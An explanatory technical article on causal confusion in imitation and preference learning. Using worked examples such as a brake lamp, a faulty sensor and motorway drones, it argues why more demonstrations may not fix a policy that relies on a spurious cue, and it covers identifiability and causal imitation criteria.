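# Why more demonstrations may not correct a policy that has learned the wrong cause

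## Learning from demonstrations and preferences, and how a spurious cue gets in

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car, guiding a robot arm or writing model answers for a chatbot. The trained program, called a policy, takes in an observation and outputs an action. A policy can develop causal confusion, which means it relies on something that accompanied the expert's actions in the recordings but didn't cause them. Tests on recorded data can fail to reveal this fault. Researchers disagree about when a larger dataset corrects it.

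### Copying the expert

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The observation x is the input, the expert's action a is the label, and training adjusts the policy π to minimise

L(π) = −E[ log π(a | x) ]

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on seeing x, and E is the average over the recorded pairs. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's choices and the policy's, a measure of how much the two probability distributions differ. Given unlimited recordings and a flexible enough policy, the loss is therefore lowest when the policy matches the expert's conditional distribution p(a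 | x) on the observations that occur in the recordings, but the loss does not constrain what the policy does on other observations.

Behavioral cloning goes back at least to 1964, and *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) still calls it a foundational technique for large-scale robot control. Developers of language models also use it and call it supervised fine-tuning. In their case, the observation is a prompt and the action is a response written by an expert.

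### Held-out accuracy and performance in use

Developers usually check a fitted policy by measuring its loss on recordings held out from training. This works well for a program that labels photographs, since its answers don't affect which photograph comes next. But a policy's actions change what it observes. If a cloned driver drifts slightly to the right, the camera shows the road from an angle that the human expert rarely produced, so the policy has had little practice there and may drift further. The resulting difference between the inputs in training and in use is called covariate shift.

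Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes, in expectation, over a task of T steps. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, about one run in ten would contain a mistake if slips had no after-effects. But because one slip can spoil every step that follows it, the worst case is an average of 100 mistakes per run. Some problems are that bad, though Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, note that practitioners have often found plain cloning effective. Ross and colleagues' remedy was to have the expert label the situations that the learner reaches.

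Low held-out loss is therefore rather weak evidence of a good policy, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) repeats this warning for current robots. Park and Levine tested the link between loss and success in a simulated robot benchmark, where scripts with human-like habits generate as many demonstrations as needed. They trained several policies on inputs that differed only in the relative scale of their dimensions, so every policy had the same information. The losses were almost indistinguishable, but the success rates differed substantially. On one task, they also measured each policy's error on the states it reached by itself, and this tracked success better than held-out error did.

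### Learning from preferences

For some tasks a person can judge behaviour more easily than demonstrate it. Developers then collect comparisons: a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt, or two robot trajectories, and picks one. The usual way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a hidden reward r behind each option:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

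Two responses with equal rewards each have an even chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

A reward model is a function that training fits to these choices, by minimising −E[ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ], where x is the prompt, y_w the winning response and y_l the losing one. This is prediction from recordings again, with the labeller's choice in place of the expert's action. The next step optimises a policy against the fitted reward by maximising

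E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution: π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The exponential applies to the reward model's errors too, so a bias that barely shows in the comparisons can come to dominate what the policy writes. If the reward model scores a padded answer 0.5 too high and β is 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of that answer against an otherwise equal plain one by e⁵, or about 148.

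*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the face from the front. The signed distance between spoon and mouth therefore correlated with the unsigned distance, and the reward model learned to rely on the signed one. The model ranked 97.6 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, but it gave its highest scores to a spoon that travelled past the mouth and behind the patient's head, and the robot that optimised this reward moved the spoon that way.

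### Seeing a value and setting it

We can describe what went wrong in such cases with a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains these graphs with a farm example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects the rain and how long the farmer runs the sprinkler, and both the rain and the sprinkler make the pavement slippery. The season is a confounder of the rain and the sprinkler, meaning a common cause that makes them correlate although neither affects the other.

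In an invented example, half the days fall in a wet season with rain on 80 per cent of days, and half in a dry season with rain on 10 per cent. The farmer runs the sprinkler on 10 per cent of wet-season days and 90 per cent of dry-season days, and either water source makes the pavement slippery. Nine in ten of the days with the sprinkler off fall in the wet season, so the pavement is slippery on 73 per cent of them, which is p(slippery | off). If somebody shuts the sprinkler off for the whole year, the season no longer affects whether the sprinkler is on, and the pavement is slippery on 45 per cent of days, which is p(slippery | do(off)). The do marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows that normally lead into it.

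More years of the same records would make the estimate of 73 more precise but bring it no closer to 45. A farmer who had recorded the season could still get 45 without touching the sprinkler, by calculating the share of sprinkler-off days that were slippery within each season and averaging over the seasons. The 45 is then identifiable, meaning that the data distribution and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If the farmer recorded neither the season nor the rain, the confounder is hidden and the 45 isn't identifiable. The calculation also needs some sprinkler-off days in both seasons, because it can only average over situations in the support of the data, which are those that occur with positive probability.

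Behavioural cloning fits p(action | x), which describes what the expert did when x occurred. If the policy will face shifted inputs, it is more useful to know p(action | do(x)), which describes what the expert would do if x were set by an intervention rather than by its usual causes. The two distributions are equal exactly when there is no confounding.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of an imagined car whose dashboard has a lamp that comes on when the driver brakes. Model A learns from images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake only when the lamp is on.

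Braking causes the lamp to light, but the lamp also predicts braking, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. In the causal graph, the previous situation and the previous action are confounders because they influence both the lamp and the current action. The expert is nearly always braking in recorded frames where the lamp is lit, but would ignore the lamp if someone switched it on and off at random. When model A drives, its own actions control the lamp, which stays dark until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake while the lamp is dark. De Haan and colleagues also produced this pattern in simple control tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs.

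Model A's input also showed the pedestrian, so the model didn't have to use the lamp. But using the lamp raised the loss only slightly, because the lamp gives the wrong answer only in the few frames where braking starts or stops.

### Why this differs from overfitting

A policy overfits when it learns patterns that appear in its training data only by chance. If the only three rainy drives in a dataset happened to end in left turns, a policy might link rain to turning left, and training on a hundred more rainy drives would remove that link. The usual symptom is a low training loss with a high held-out loss, and the gap closes as the sample grows.

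With causal confusion, the link is a real feature of the source, so held-out recordings contain it too. Length is a well-known example in preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons across open datasets. Reward models amplify this imbalance. Wang and colleagues stress that such surface cues "genuinely predict" the choice in the training distribution. Ten times as many pairs from the same source would give a more precise estimate of the same imbalance.

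Park and Levine trained policies on a continuous stream of fresh demonstrations, which rules out overfitting, and gave some of them a window of past states as extra input. Those policies fitted the expert's actions better but could still perform worse. The explanation may be causal confusion, with the policy repeating its previous action, or it may be that a larger input space leaves more room for covariate shift of any kind. Park and Levine don't decide between the two, so their experiment rules out a shortage of samples but doesn't establish the cause.

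In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They add a small correction module to a frozen robot model. A human operator takes over when the robot errs, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's. They prove that if the module also receives the model's action as an input, its best solution on any training set is to cancel that action and imitate the operator from scratch, a shortcut that "no amount of data removes". The theorem holds at every sample size, but the harm seems to depend on scale. A small module can't learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers, but a large one with endless takeovers might become a perfectly good clone of the operator. Guo and colleagues fixed the problem by withholding the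 model's action from the module. With two hours of human data, success at a real socket-insertion task rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

### Three meanings of "more data"

A carmaker with model A on its hands might respond by collecting more data, and that could mean any of three things.

Recording the same drivers in the same cars for another million kilometres would add more frames in which the lamp and the braking don't match, but the share of such frames in the dataset would stay the same. If the lamp and the braking matched in every frame, there would be no such frames to collect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same distinction for preference data. Nobody can disentangle perfectly correlated features, and disentangling strongly correlated ones takes large amounts of data.

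It could record samples from more varied sources, such as cars with a dead lamp or test vehicles in which the lamp flickers at random. These samples would weaken the correlation and extend the support of the data to situations that the first fleet never produced. A thousand more cars that differ only in paint and upholstery would add variety without weakening the correlation.

Or it could record more input variables per sample, which can help or hurt. Noting the season led the farmer to the right answer, but adding the dashboard caused model A's fault. A record of past actions might both help and hurt, since it can contain information the expert used and also predicts the expert's next action very well.

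In theory, whether any of the three removes the policy's reliance on the cue depends on whether unlimited data of that kind would make the expert's response to do(x) identifiable. In practice, it also depends on whether training on a finite dataset produces a policy that doesn't rely on the lamp, when one that does scores almost as well.

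## What unlimited demonstrations settle when the learner sees everything the expert sees

Researchers disagree about whether enough recordings of the same drivers in the same cars would stop model A from relying on the brake lamp. De Haan and colleagues think model A has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause, and that the learner must intervene to find the real cause. Spencer and colleagues blame a shortage of data or a model that can't represent the expert, and they expect cloning to work once neither is a problem.

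### The brake lamp in numbers

Suppose hazards appear at random and last 20 frames on average, with an average gap of 180 frames between them. The expert brakes in every frame with a hazard and in no others. The lamp shows whether the car was braking in the previous frame, and the learner sees both the hazard and the lamp. A hazard and the gap after it last 200 frames on average, so a recording of 100,000 frames contains about 500 hazards and 10,000 frames of braking.

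A policy that copies the lamp makes two mistakes per hazard. It doesn't brake in the first frame of the hazard, when the lamp is still dark, and it brakes in the first frame after it ends, when the lamp is still lit. With two mistakes in 200 frames, it is 99 per cent accurate on the recordings, but on the road, like model A, it never starts braking. A policy that reads the hazard is 100 per cent accurate and brakes on time.

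Both policies fit 99,000 of the 100,000 frames equally well, so only the 1,000 frames where the two cues disagree can move the learner from one policy to the other.

### What a robust policy has to know

De Haan and colleagues split the observation into variables X₁ to Xₙ. An unknown subset of these causes the expert's action A, and the rest are nuisance variables like the lamp. A candidate causal graph is a list of the variables that have an arrow to A, so there are 2ⁿ candidates. De Haan and colleagues argue that any shift in the inputs amounts to an intervention on X, so a policy that gets p(A | do(X)) right is safe under every such shift.

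Their Proposition 1 states that if a model of the expert and a learner's model agree on p(A | do(X)) for every value of X and A, and both models are faithful, then they have the same graph. A model is faithful if its graph accounts for every independence in the distribution.

The proof relies on the fact that setting all of X from outside removes every arrow into X, including those from the previous frame. Only a direct arrow can then link Xᵢ to A, so A depends on Xᵢ exactly when that arrow exists. If two models predict the same results for every intervention, A depends on the same variables in both, so they contain the same arrows.

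The proposition shows that the right answers imply the right graph. It doesn't show how a learner could get those answers, or rule out getting them by plain cloning. It also requires the right answer at every value of X, whereas a policy in use needs it only in the situations it reaches.

A later theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a similar conclusion in a much more general setting. It concerns an agent that makes a decision from partial observations and knows how its environment has changed. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable (for example, by fixing, shifting or flipping it), and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

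If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, then in almost every environment an outsider who sees only its choices can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the utility. The outsider does this by mixing interventions in varying proportions and noting the proportions at which the agent's choice changes. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

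This means a larger sample may not help. Suppose hospital records establish exactly how often fever and a certain infection occur together. A graph in which the infection causes the fever fits the records exactly as well as the reverse graph. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient takes a fever-suppressing drug needs to know which graph is right, because only the first implies that patients without a fever there are as likely to be infected as patients in general. More records of the same kind can't settle which is right without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt make the general point that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, and so can't become robust in this sense either.

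It is less clear how much of this applies to driving, because the theorems cover only decisions that don't affect the environment on which the utility depends, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proofs. The theorems also assume robustness to changes in every variable, whereas a cloned driver mainly has to handle the shift that its own driving causes. For that, it must ignore the lamp but needn't know why pedestrians step into the road. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), also suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. It includes a proof that an optimal agent concerned only with the immediate result needn't learn how its environment changes from state to state.

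### Why the recordings may not reveal the graph

Some algorithms try to infer a causal graph from recordings alone. The PC algorithm, a standard choice, tests which variables become independent given other variables, and keeps the graphs that match the pattern. For imitation, de Haan and colleagues reduce this to one test per input. An input is a cause of the expert's action if it still carries information about that action once the previous observation and action are known.

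The test works in the braking example. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The hazard and the lamp share similar amounts with the expert's action, 0.47 and 0.40 bits. Given Z, the hazard still shares 0.07 bits with the action, because nobody could have predicted exactly when the hazard would start or stop. The lamp shares none, because it only repeats the previous action.

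De Haan and colleagues ran the same test on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The expert's action depends on the car's two state variables, position and speed. The researchers added the previous action to the input as a nuisance variable.

| Input | Information shared with the expert's action (bits) | The same, given Z (bits) |
|---|---|---|
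| First state variable (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second state variable (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

On these figures, none of the three inputs would count as a cause under the test, and the nuisance variable keeps the most information. The simulator computes the new position and speed from the old ones and the action, with no randomness, so Z already contains everything the current state could add. The small values in the last column are presumably estimation error, and if so, more data would only bring them closer to zero.

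This is a failure of faithfulness, because the data contain an independence that the graph doesn't account for. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the simplest case, a chain X → Y → Z in which X completely determines Y. For example, X could be a switch, Y a lamp that always matches the switch, and Z a moth that flies to the lamp. Given the switch, the lamp adds no information about the moth, so the PC algorithm removes the link between the lamp and the moth. Given the lamp, the switch adds none either, so the algorithm also removes the link between the switch and the moth, leaving the moth connected to neither.

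De Haan and colleagues think such determinism is very common in realistic imitation problems. Examples include the frame of the car, which looks the same in every image, and a goal that stays fixed throughout an episode. They conclude that the learner has to intervene.

### Why cloning may not need the graph

That conclusion would matter less if a learner could act well without finding the graph, and Spencer and colleagues argue that cloning makes this possible. They start from the fact that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is not hidden in these experiments.

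The lamp is misleading on its own. The expert is braking in 95 per cent of the frames where the lamp is lit, because 19 of every 20 such frames still have the hazard. If someone lit the lamp at random, the expert would be braking in only 10 per cent of those frames, because that is how often there is a hazard. But behavioural cloning fits the action to the whole observation, which includes the hazard, and the past affects the expert's action only through the hazard. Once the hazard is given, the lamp doesn't change how likely the expert is to brake, whether it lit by itself or someone lit it. So p(a | x) equals p(a | do(x)) for the full observation, although the two differ for the lamp alone.

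Both descriptions of the graph are therefore right, but they concern different pairs of variables. The past confounds the lamp and the action, as de Haan and colleagues write, but it doesn't confound the full observation and the action, and cloning depends on that second pair. For the same reason, cloning need not fail on MountainCar even though the discovery test does. The test measures what an input adds to the previous frame, while cloning depends on what the input adds to the other current inputs. The previous action adds nothing to the position and speed on which the expert acts.

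Spencer and colleagues conclude from this that cloning is consistent, meaning that it converges on the expert's behaviour as the sample grows, if the learner observes all the variables, the data have full support, and the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. They describe the remaining problem as "one of finite data regime and/or model misspecification". *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives this view more formal support with a proof that a cloned policy earns the expert's expected reward when there is no unobserved confounding.

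Spencer and colleagues also reran standard benchmarks with stronger optimisation, using 25 expert trajectories for each task. On MountainCar, the expert scored −99.6, a clone −107.8, and a clone that also saw the previous action −105.4, which fits their view. On a simulated walking robot, however, adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451. The expert scored 5,496, and the results varied widely. So even with a capable learner, the extra input can lower performance at that sample size.

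Guo and colleagues complain that Spencer's group "even denied" the existence of causal confusion, but one of their results fits that denial quite well. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the frozen robot model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time alone. Success rose to 95 per cent with the correction module, but fell to 40 per cent when the module also received the frozen model's action. Too few takeovers and too little capacity can explain that drop, though someone who diagnosed causal confusion would also suggest removing an input.

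### When the cues never disagree

Full support is a hard condition to meet. Suppose the recorder stores each image just after the driver acts, so the lamp in the image shows the current action. The hazard and the lamp then agree in all 100,000 frames. Nobody can compute p(brake | hazard, dark lamp) from these data, because no frame shows a hazard with a dark lamp.

At least four policies fit these recordings perfectly. One brakes when there is a hazard, one when the lamp is lit, one when both are true, and one when either is true. In use, the policy has to choose each action before the lamp can show it, so the lamp again shows the previous action. The lamp policy and the "both" policy never start braking. The "either" policy starts on time but never stops, because its own braking keeps the lamp lit. Only the hazard policy drives properly. All four have the same training loss at every sample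 size, so the data can't separate them, and which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm and its settings.

Two kinds of frame would separate these policies. Frames where the expert brakes for a hazard while the lamp is dark rule out the lamp policy and the "both" policy. Frames where the expert doesn't brake when the lamp is lit and the road is clear rule out the "either" policy. A single car with a faulty lamp could supply both kinds.

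In the original example, where the lamp lags by one frame, the hazard policy is identifiable, but the speed of learning depends on the number of hazards rather than the number of frames. Recording at ten times the frame rate would turn the 100,000 frames into a million, but each hazard would still contribute only two frames in which the cues disagree, so the total number of such frames would stay at 1,000. The lamp policy's accuracy would rise to 99.9 per cent, making the spurious cue look better than before.

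### Three regimes of difficulty

The recordings must contain every relevant situation, and the learner must be able to reproduce the expert's behavior. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes according to whether these conditions hold.

| Regime | Can the learner reproduce the expert? | Does the expert visit every state that the learner visits? | Extra cost of cloning over T steps |
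|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero as the error ε does |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if sometimes rarely | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε |

ε is the policy's error rate on the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1. C is the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit the same state. The quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small in tasks where one mistake is easy to repair.

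The learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most TCuε. The difference is a sum over T time steps, where each term is the average harm done by the learner's action in the states the learner visits. Averaging over the expert's states instead can understate that harm by a factor of at most C. In the expert's states, the learner errs with probability ε and each error adds at most u to the total cost, so each of the T terms is at most Cuε.

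In the run of 1,000 steps with one error in 10,000, T²ε is 100. If C is 10 and u is 5, the bound TCuε is 5. The third bound, uTε, is 0.5, but it holds only if the learner has the same low error rate on the states it reaches itself, which Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, is designed to achieve. In the hard regime, no method can avoid the T²ε worst case without going back to the expert, because the recordings don't show how to recover from states that the expert never entered.

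In the braking example, C is 20, and a policy with few errors on the recordings can have many on the road. A policy that brakes only when there is a hazard and the lamp is lit is 99.5 per cent accurate on the recordings with the lagging lamp, because it errs only in the first frame of each hazard. On the road it never brakes, so it is wrong in 10 per cent of frames if hazards come and go regardless of whether the car brakes. The expert spends one frame of each hazard with the lamp dark, while this policy spends all twenty that way. A policy that ignored the lamp and erred in a random 0.5 per cent of frames would have the same error rate on the road. Spencer and colleagues describe this uneven distribution of errors as the real fault. The learner comes to rely on features that predict the action well, and its errors concentrate in the states where feedback multiplies them.

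In the easy regime, the recommended approach is to collect as much data as possible and use a broad class of policies. The reasoning holds even without full support, provided that ε reaches exactly zero, because a clone that starts where the expert started and never errs can't leave the situations the expert encountered. Untested combinations of cues then matter only if something other than the clone's errors produces them, such as a recorder that stores its images late or a change of car. If ε is small but not zero, the clone's mistakes will eventually lead it to some of those combinations.

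### A sensor that errs on 3 per cent of frames

So far the learner has seen the hazard perfectly. In this case its sensor is wrong at random in 3 per cent of frames, sometimes missing a hazard and sometimes reporting one that isn't there. The expert still sees the hazard itself, and the lamp again shows the previous action. The four combinations of sensor reading and lamp state occur as follows in 100,000 frames of demonstrations.

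| Lamp | Sensor | Frames with a hazard | Frames without | Chance of a hazard | Most accurate choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Alarm | 485 | 2,685 | 15.3% | Don't brake |
| Dark | No alarm | 15 | 86,815 | 0.02% | Don't brake |
| Lit | Alarm | 9,215 | 15 | 99.8% | Brake |
| Lit | No alarm | 285 | 485 | 37.0% | Don't brake |

The first row matters most. When the lamp is dark, the expert was not braking a frame ago, so the chance that a hazard has just begun is only 1 in 180. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hazard given an alarm as well is

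0.97 × (1/180) / [0.97 × (1/180) + 0.03 × (179/180)] = 0.97 / 6.34 ≈ 0.153

Most alarms that occur while the lamp is dark are therefore false. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, prove that the most accurate deterministic clone picks the most probable action for each input. Here, that clone brakes only in the third row. It errs in 485 + 15 + 15 + 285 = 800 frames, so it is 99.2 per cent accurate. It can't start braking, because it brakes only if the lamp is already lit.

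A policy that relies on the sensor and ignores the lamp is wrong in 3,000 frames, so it is 97 per cent accurate on the recordings. On the road it still agrees with the expert in 97 per cent of frames, while the policy that scored higher on the recordings agrees in only 90 per cent and misses every hazard. Held-out accuracy would therefore select the wrong policy. The table already gives the long-run proportions, so a longer recording would lead to the same choice with more confidence.

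This can happen even with a good sensor. Hazards begin in 1 frame in 180, and the most accurate policy brakes at an alarm with a dark lamp only if the sensor errs less often than that. A record of earlier alarms wouldn't help, because in the demonstrations a dark lamp means that the previous frame had no hazard, which makes earlier alarms irrelevant. After twenty alarms in a row with a dark lamp, an exact clone would still estimate the chance of a hazard at 15 per cent.

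A policy that samples its actions from the cloned probabilities would do better, because it would brake at about 15 per cent of those alarms and could then follow the lit lamp. But if the lengths of hazards are as random as their starts, more than a fifth would pass without any braking.

The example violates the assumption behind the case for cloning. The hazard is now a hidden common cause of the lamp's state and the current action, because it persists from frame to frame and affects the lamp through the previous braking. Holding the learner's inputs fixed no longer blocks that path. When there is an alarm and the lamp is dark, the expert brakes in 15 per cent of frames. If someone has switched the lamp off, the expert brakes in 78 per cent of frames with an alarm, because 9,700 of the 12,400 alarms in the table are genuine.

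A learner could get that 78 per cent from the existing recordings by leaving out the lamp. But the recordings don't show that the lamp is the input to leave out, because an expert who did consult the lamp could have produced the same frequencies. Choosing which input to leave out therefore requires outside knowledge of how cars work or an experiment.

Bo and Ghassami prove a related result for experts who react to something the learner only measures with error, such as road friction. They regard cloning from the measurements as sensible if nothing changes between training and use. If the sensors or the environment change, cloning can converge on a biased policy, and more demonstrations don't remove the bias. They consider outside changes, such as a move to another hospital with differently calibrated devices, whereas in the braking example the policy itself causes the change by failing to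 brake.

Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would do harm even with infinite data. They place this problem in the Goldilocks regime, because the noisy sensor prevents the learner from matching the expert even though the recordings cover every relevant situation. So far, the two camps make the same prediction and differ mainly in vocabulary.

But the choice of words does affect the remedy. For this regime, Spencer and colleagues propose correcting the covariate shift, and the simplest version of their method, ALICE, gives more weight to recorded states that the learner visits often. If the weights depended only on the sensor and the lamp, each of the 485 genuine alarms and 2,685 false ones in the first row would get the same weight, and the chance of a hazard would stay at 15 per cent. Raising it to 78 per cent would require weighting each genuine alarm about twenty times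 as heavily as each false one, which the learner can't do without observing the hazard.

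## When the expert acts on information the learner lacks

The faulty sensor in the braking example hid the hazard from the learner but not from the expert. Such gaps are common, because people who demonstrate a task use whatever they can see and hear, but the recorder stores only part of it. A learner can sometimes match the expert anyway, depending on how the missing variable connects to the action and the outcome, and on which of its inputs the learner uses.

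### Matching the expert's results

The main example in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) involves drones that film motorway traffic. The drone records a driver's acceleration and the speeds and positions of the driver's car and the car in front. The driver also watches the front car's tail light, which the drone can't capture. The recordings also leave out the quality of the driving, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a hidden reward.

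The expert's performance is called imitable if the learner can compute, from the recordings, a policy on its own inputs that yields the same distribution of rewards as the expert's in every environment that fits the assumed causal graph. Such a policy has the same expected reward as the expert's, but it needn't take the same action at every moment.

Suppose first that the tail light affects both what the driver does and how well the manoeuvre turns out. In a toy version with two possible actions, the expert always earns a reward of 1. A clone that perfectly reproduces how often the expert takes each action, given the speeds and positions, earns 0.5 on average. Even unlimited recordings would not raise this average, because without the light, the speeds and positions don't indicate which action is right.

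If the light affects the outcome only through the driver's reaction to it, the clone can match the expert's distribution of rewards without knowing when the light is on. It can do this by drawing its actions at random with the expert's frequencies, because the outcome depends on the action and the traffic, not on whether the action suited the light.

The π-backdoor criterion separates these two cases. It first deletes from the causal graph every arrow that leaves the action, so that any remaining connection between action and outcome comes from something else, such as a common cause. The learner then needs a set of inputs that blocks every remaining path between the two. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path on which it is a common cause or a link in a chain. If the variable is a common effect of two others on the path, the path is already blocked, and holding the variable fixed opens it.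 Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable exactly when such a set exists, and that cloning the action from that set is then enough.

In the first motorway graph, the path from the action through the tail light to the outcome stays open because the learner can't hold the light fixed. In the second graph, the light has no arrow to the outcome, and the speeds and positions block all the other paths.

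### An extra input that does harm

Another motorway test adds the braking of a car in the left-hand lane. That car reacts to the same tail light and also to the weather, which affects the outcome but is not recorded. Because the car's braking is a common effect of the light and the weather, using it as an input opens a path from the action through the light, the left-hand car and the weather to the outcome. A policy trained on the front car's speed alone reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total error of 0.0018 in the probabilities, but the error was 0.2937 for a policy that also received the left-hand car's braking.

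Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) work out a similar case exactly in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. A robot at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. The wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, so the two routes succeed equally often. The expert can't sense the wind and takes the route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The learner doesn't know which way the robot is facing. It has a compass, but the compass indicates the wrong route whenever the wind blows.

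| Policy | Agrees with the expert in the demonstrations | Success, wind in 1 of 4 runs | Success, wind in 3 of 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Follows the compass | 75% | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| Ignores the compass, picks at random with the expert's frequencies | 56% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Ignores the compass, always takes the sheltered route | 67% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The policy that follows the compass would score higher on held-out data. But in windy weather, the compass indicates the exposed route whenever the robot is facing the sheltered one. The policy therefore takes the exposed route in two-thirds of windy runs, while the expert takes it in one-third. This does little harm while wind is rare, but a great deal once it is common.

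The figures are exact probabilities, so they already apply to a learner with unlimited recordings. Tagor and colleagues also prove that giving some recorded situations more weight than others can't help. Following the compass is the most accurate choice for every compass reading, so every weighting leads to the same policy. Reweighting by sensor and lamp failed in the braking example for the same reason.

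### Imitability and identifiability

A learner may be able to match the expert without knowing how well either of them performs. The drone recordings don't contain the reward, so the learner can't determine any policy's expected reward from them. In the second motorway graph, the learner can still be sure of doing as well as the expert.

In the reverse case, the learner can calculate exactly how far it will fall short of the expert but can't close the gap. Suppose a dataset contains the reward, and the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate result, but a hidden variable influences both the action and the reward. A standard formula, the front-door adjustment, then gives the effect of every action from the recordings. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment of this kind in which the expert earns 1 and every policy open to the learner earns 0.5.

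A verdict of "not imitable" concerns the worst environment that fits the graph, so imitation may still be possible with the actual probabilities. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, with the same arrows but different probabilities, the expert succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and so does a policy that always takes one particular action. Their algorithm looks for such cases. It needs a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the reward, and it solves for a policy under which this variable takes each value as often as it does under the expert. Knowing the reward function helps further. In a simulation by Bareinboim and colleagues, a learner given this function consistently beat the expert, while causally adjusted cloning only matched the expert.

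### Several actions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to tasks with many actions. Its first example is a driver who reacts to car horns, which a camera-only dataset omits. If the cameras cover the front, back and side, the learner can work out from the surrounding cars when the driver would hear a horn, and it matches the expert. Without the side camera, the learner's expected reward in the paper's toy version falls from 1 to 0.5. The extra input makes imitation possible here, unlike in the compass example.

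Replacing the expert at one step changes what the other steps achieve, so the actions can't be checked separately. The sequential π-backdoor criterion works backwards from the last action, assuming at each one that the learner has already taken over all the later ones. It accepts an action if the learner's inputs at that moment pass the single-action test in the altered graph, or if the action no longer influences the outcome once the later actions follow the learner's policy.

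The second ground covers mistakes that the learner can repair. Suppose a driver chooses a lane after hearing a traffic report that the learner doesn't hear, and a road sign later shows the same information. If the first lane matters only through the next choice of lane, a learner that chose badly can recover by basing that next choice on the sign and ignoring its current lane.

Kumor and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random environments for each of several graphs. In a graph where a later action could repair an earlier one, the average reward of policies built with the sequential criterion differed from the expert's by 0.04 per cent, which is sampling error. For policies that used all the recorded variables, the difference was 0.26 per cent. The gaps are small because using the wrong variables rarely changes the reward much in a random environment, and they varied a lot between environments.

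The same test showed that two simple rules for choosing inputs can increase error. In one graph, using every recorded variable raised the error from 0.04 to 0.13 per cent. In another, using only the expert's variables raised it from 0.05 to 0.20 per cent, because the policy needed an input that the expert did not use.

Kumor and colleagues also prove that their criterion is complete. Cloning each action from a choice of inputs that satisfies the criterion matches the expert's reward. If no choice satisfies it, no method can guarantee a match from the graph and any number of recordings. They prove this by constructing an environment with the same graph in which the outcome reveals what the learner doesn't know.

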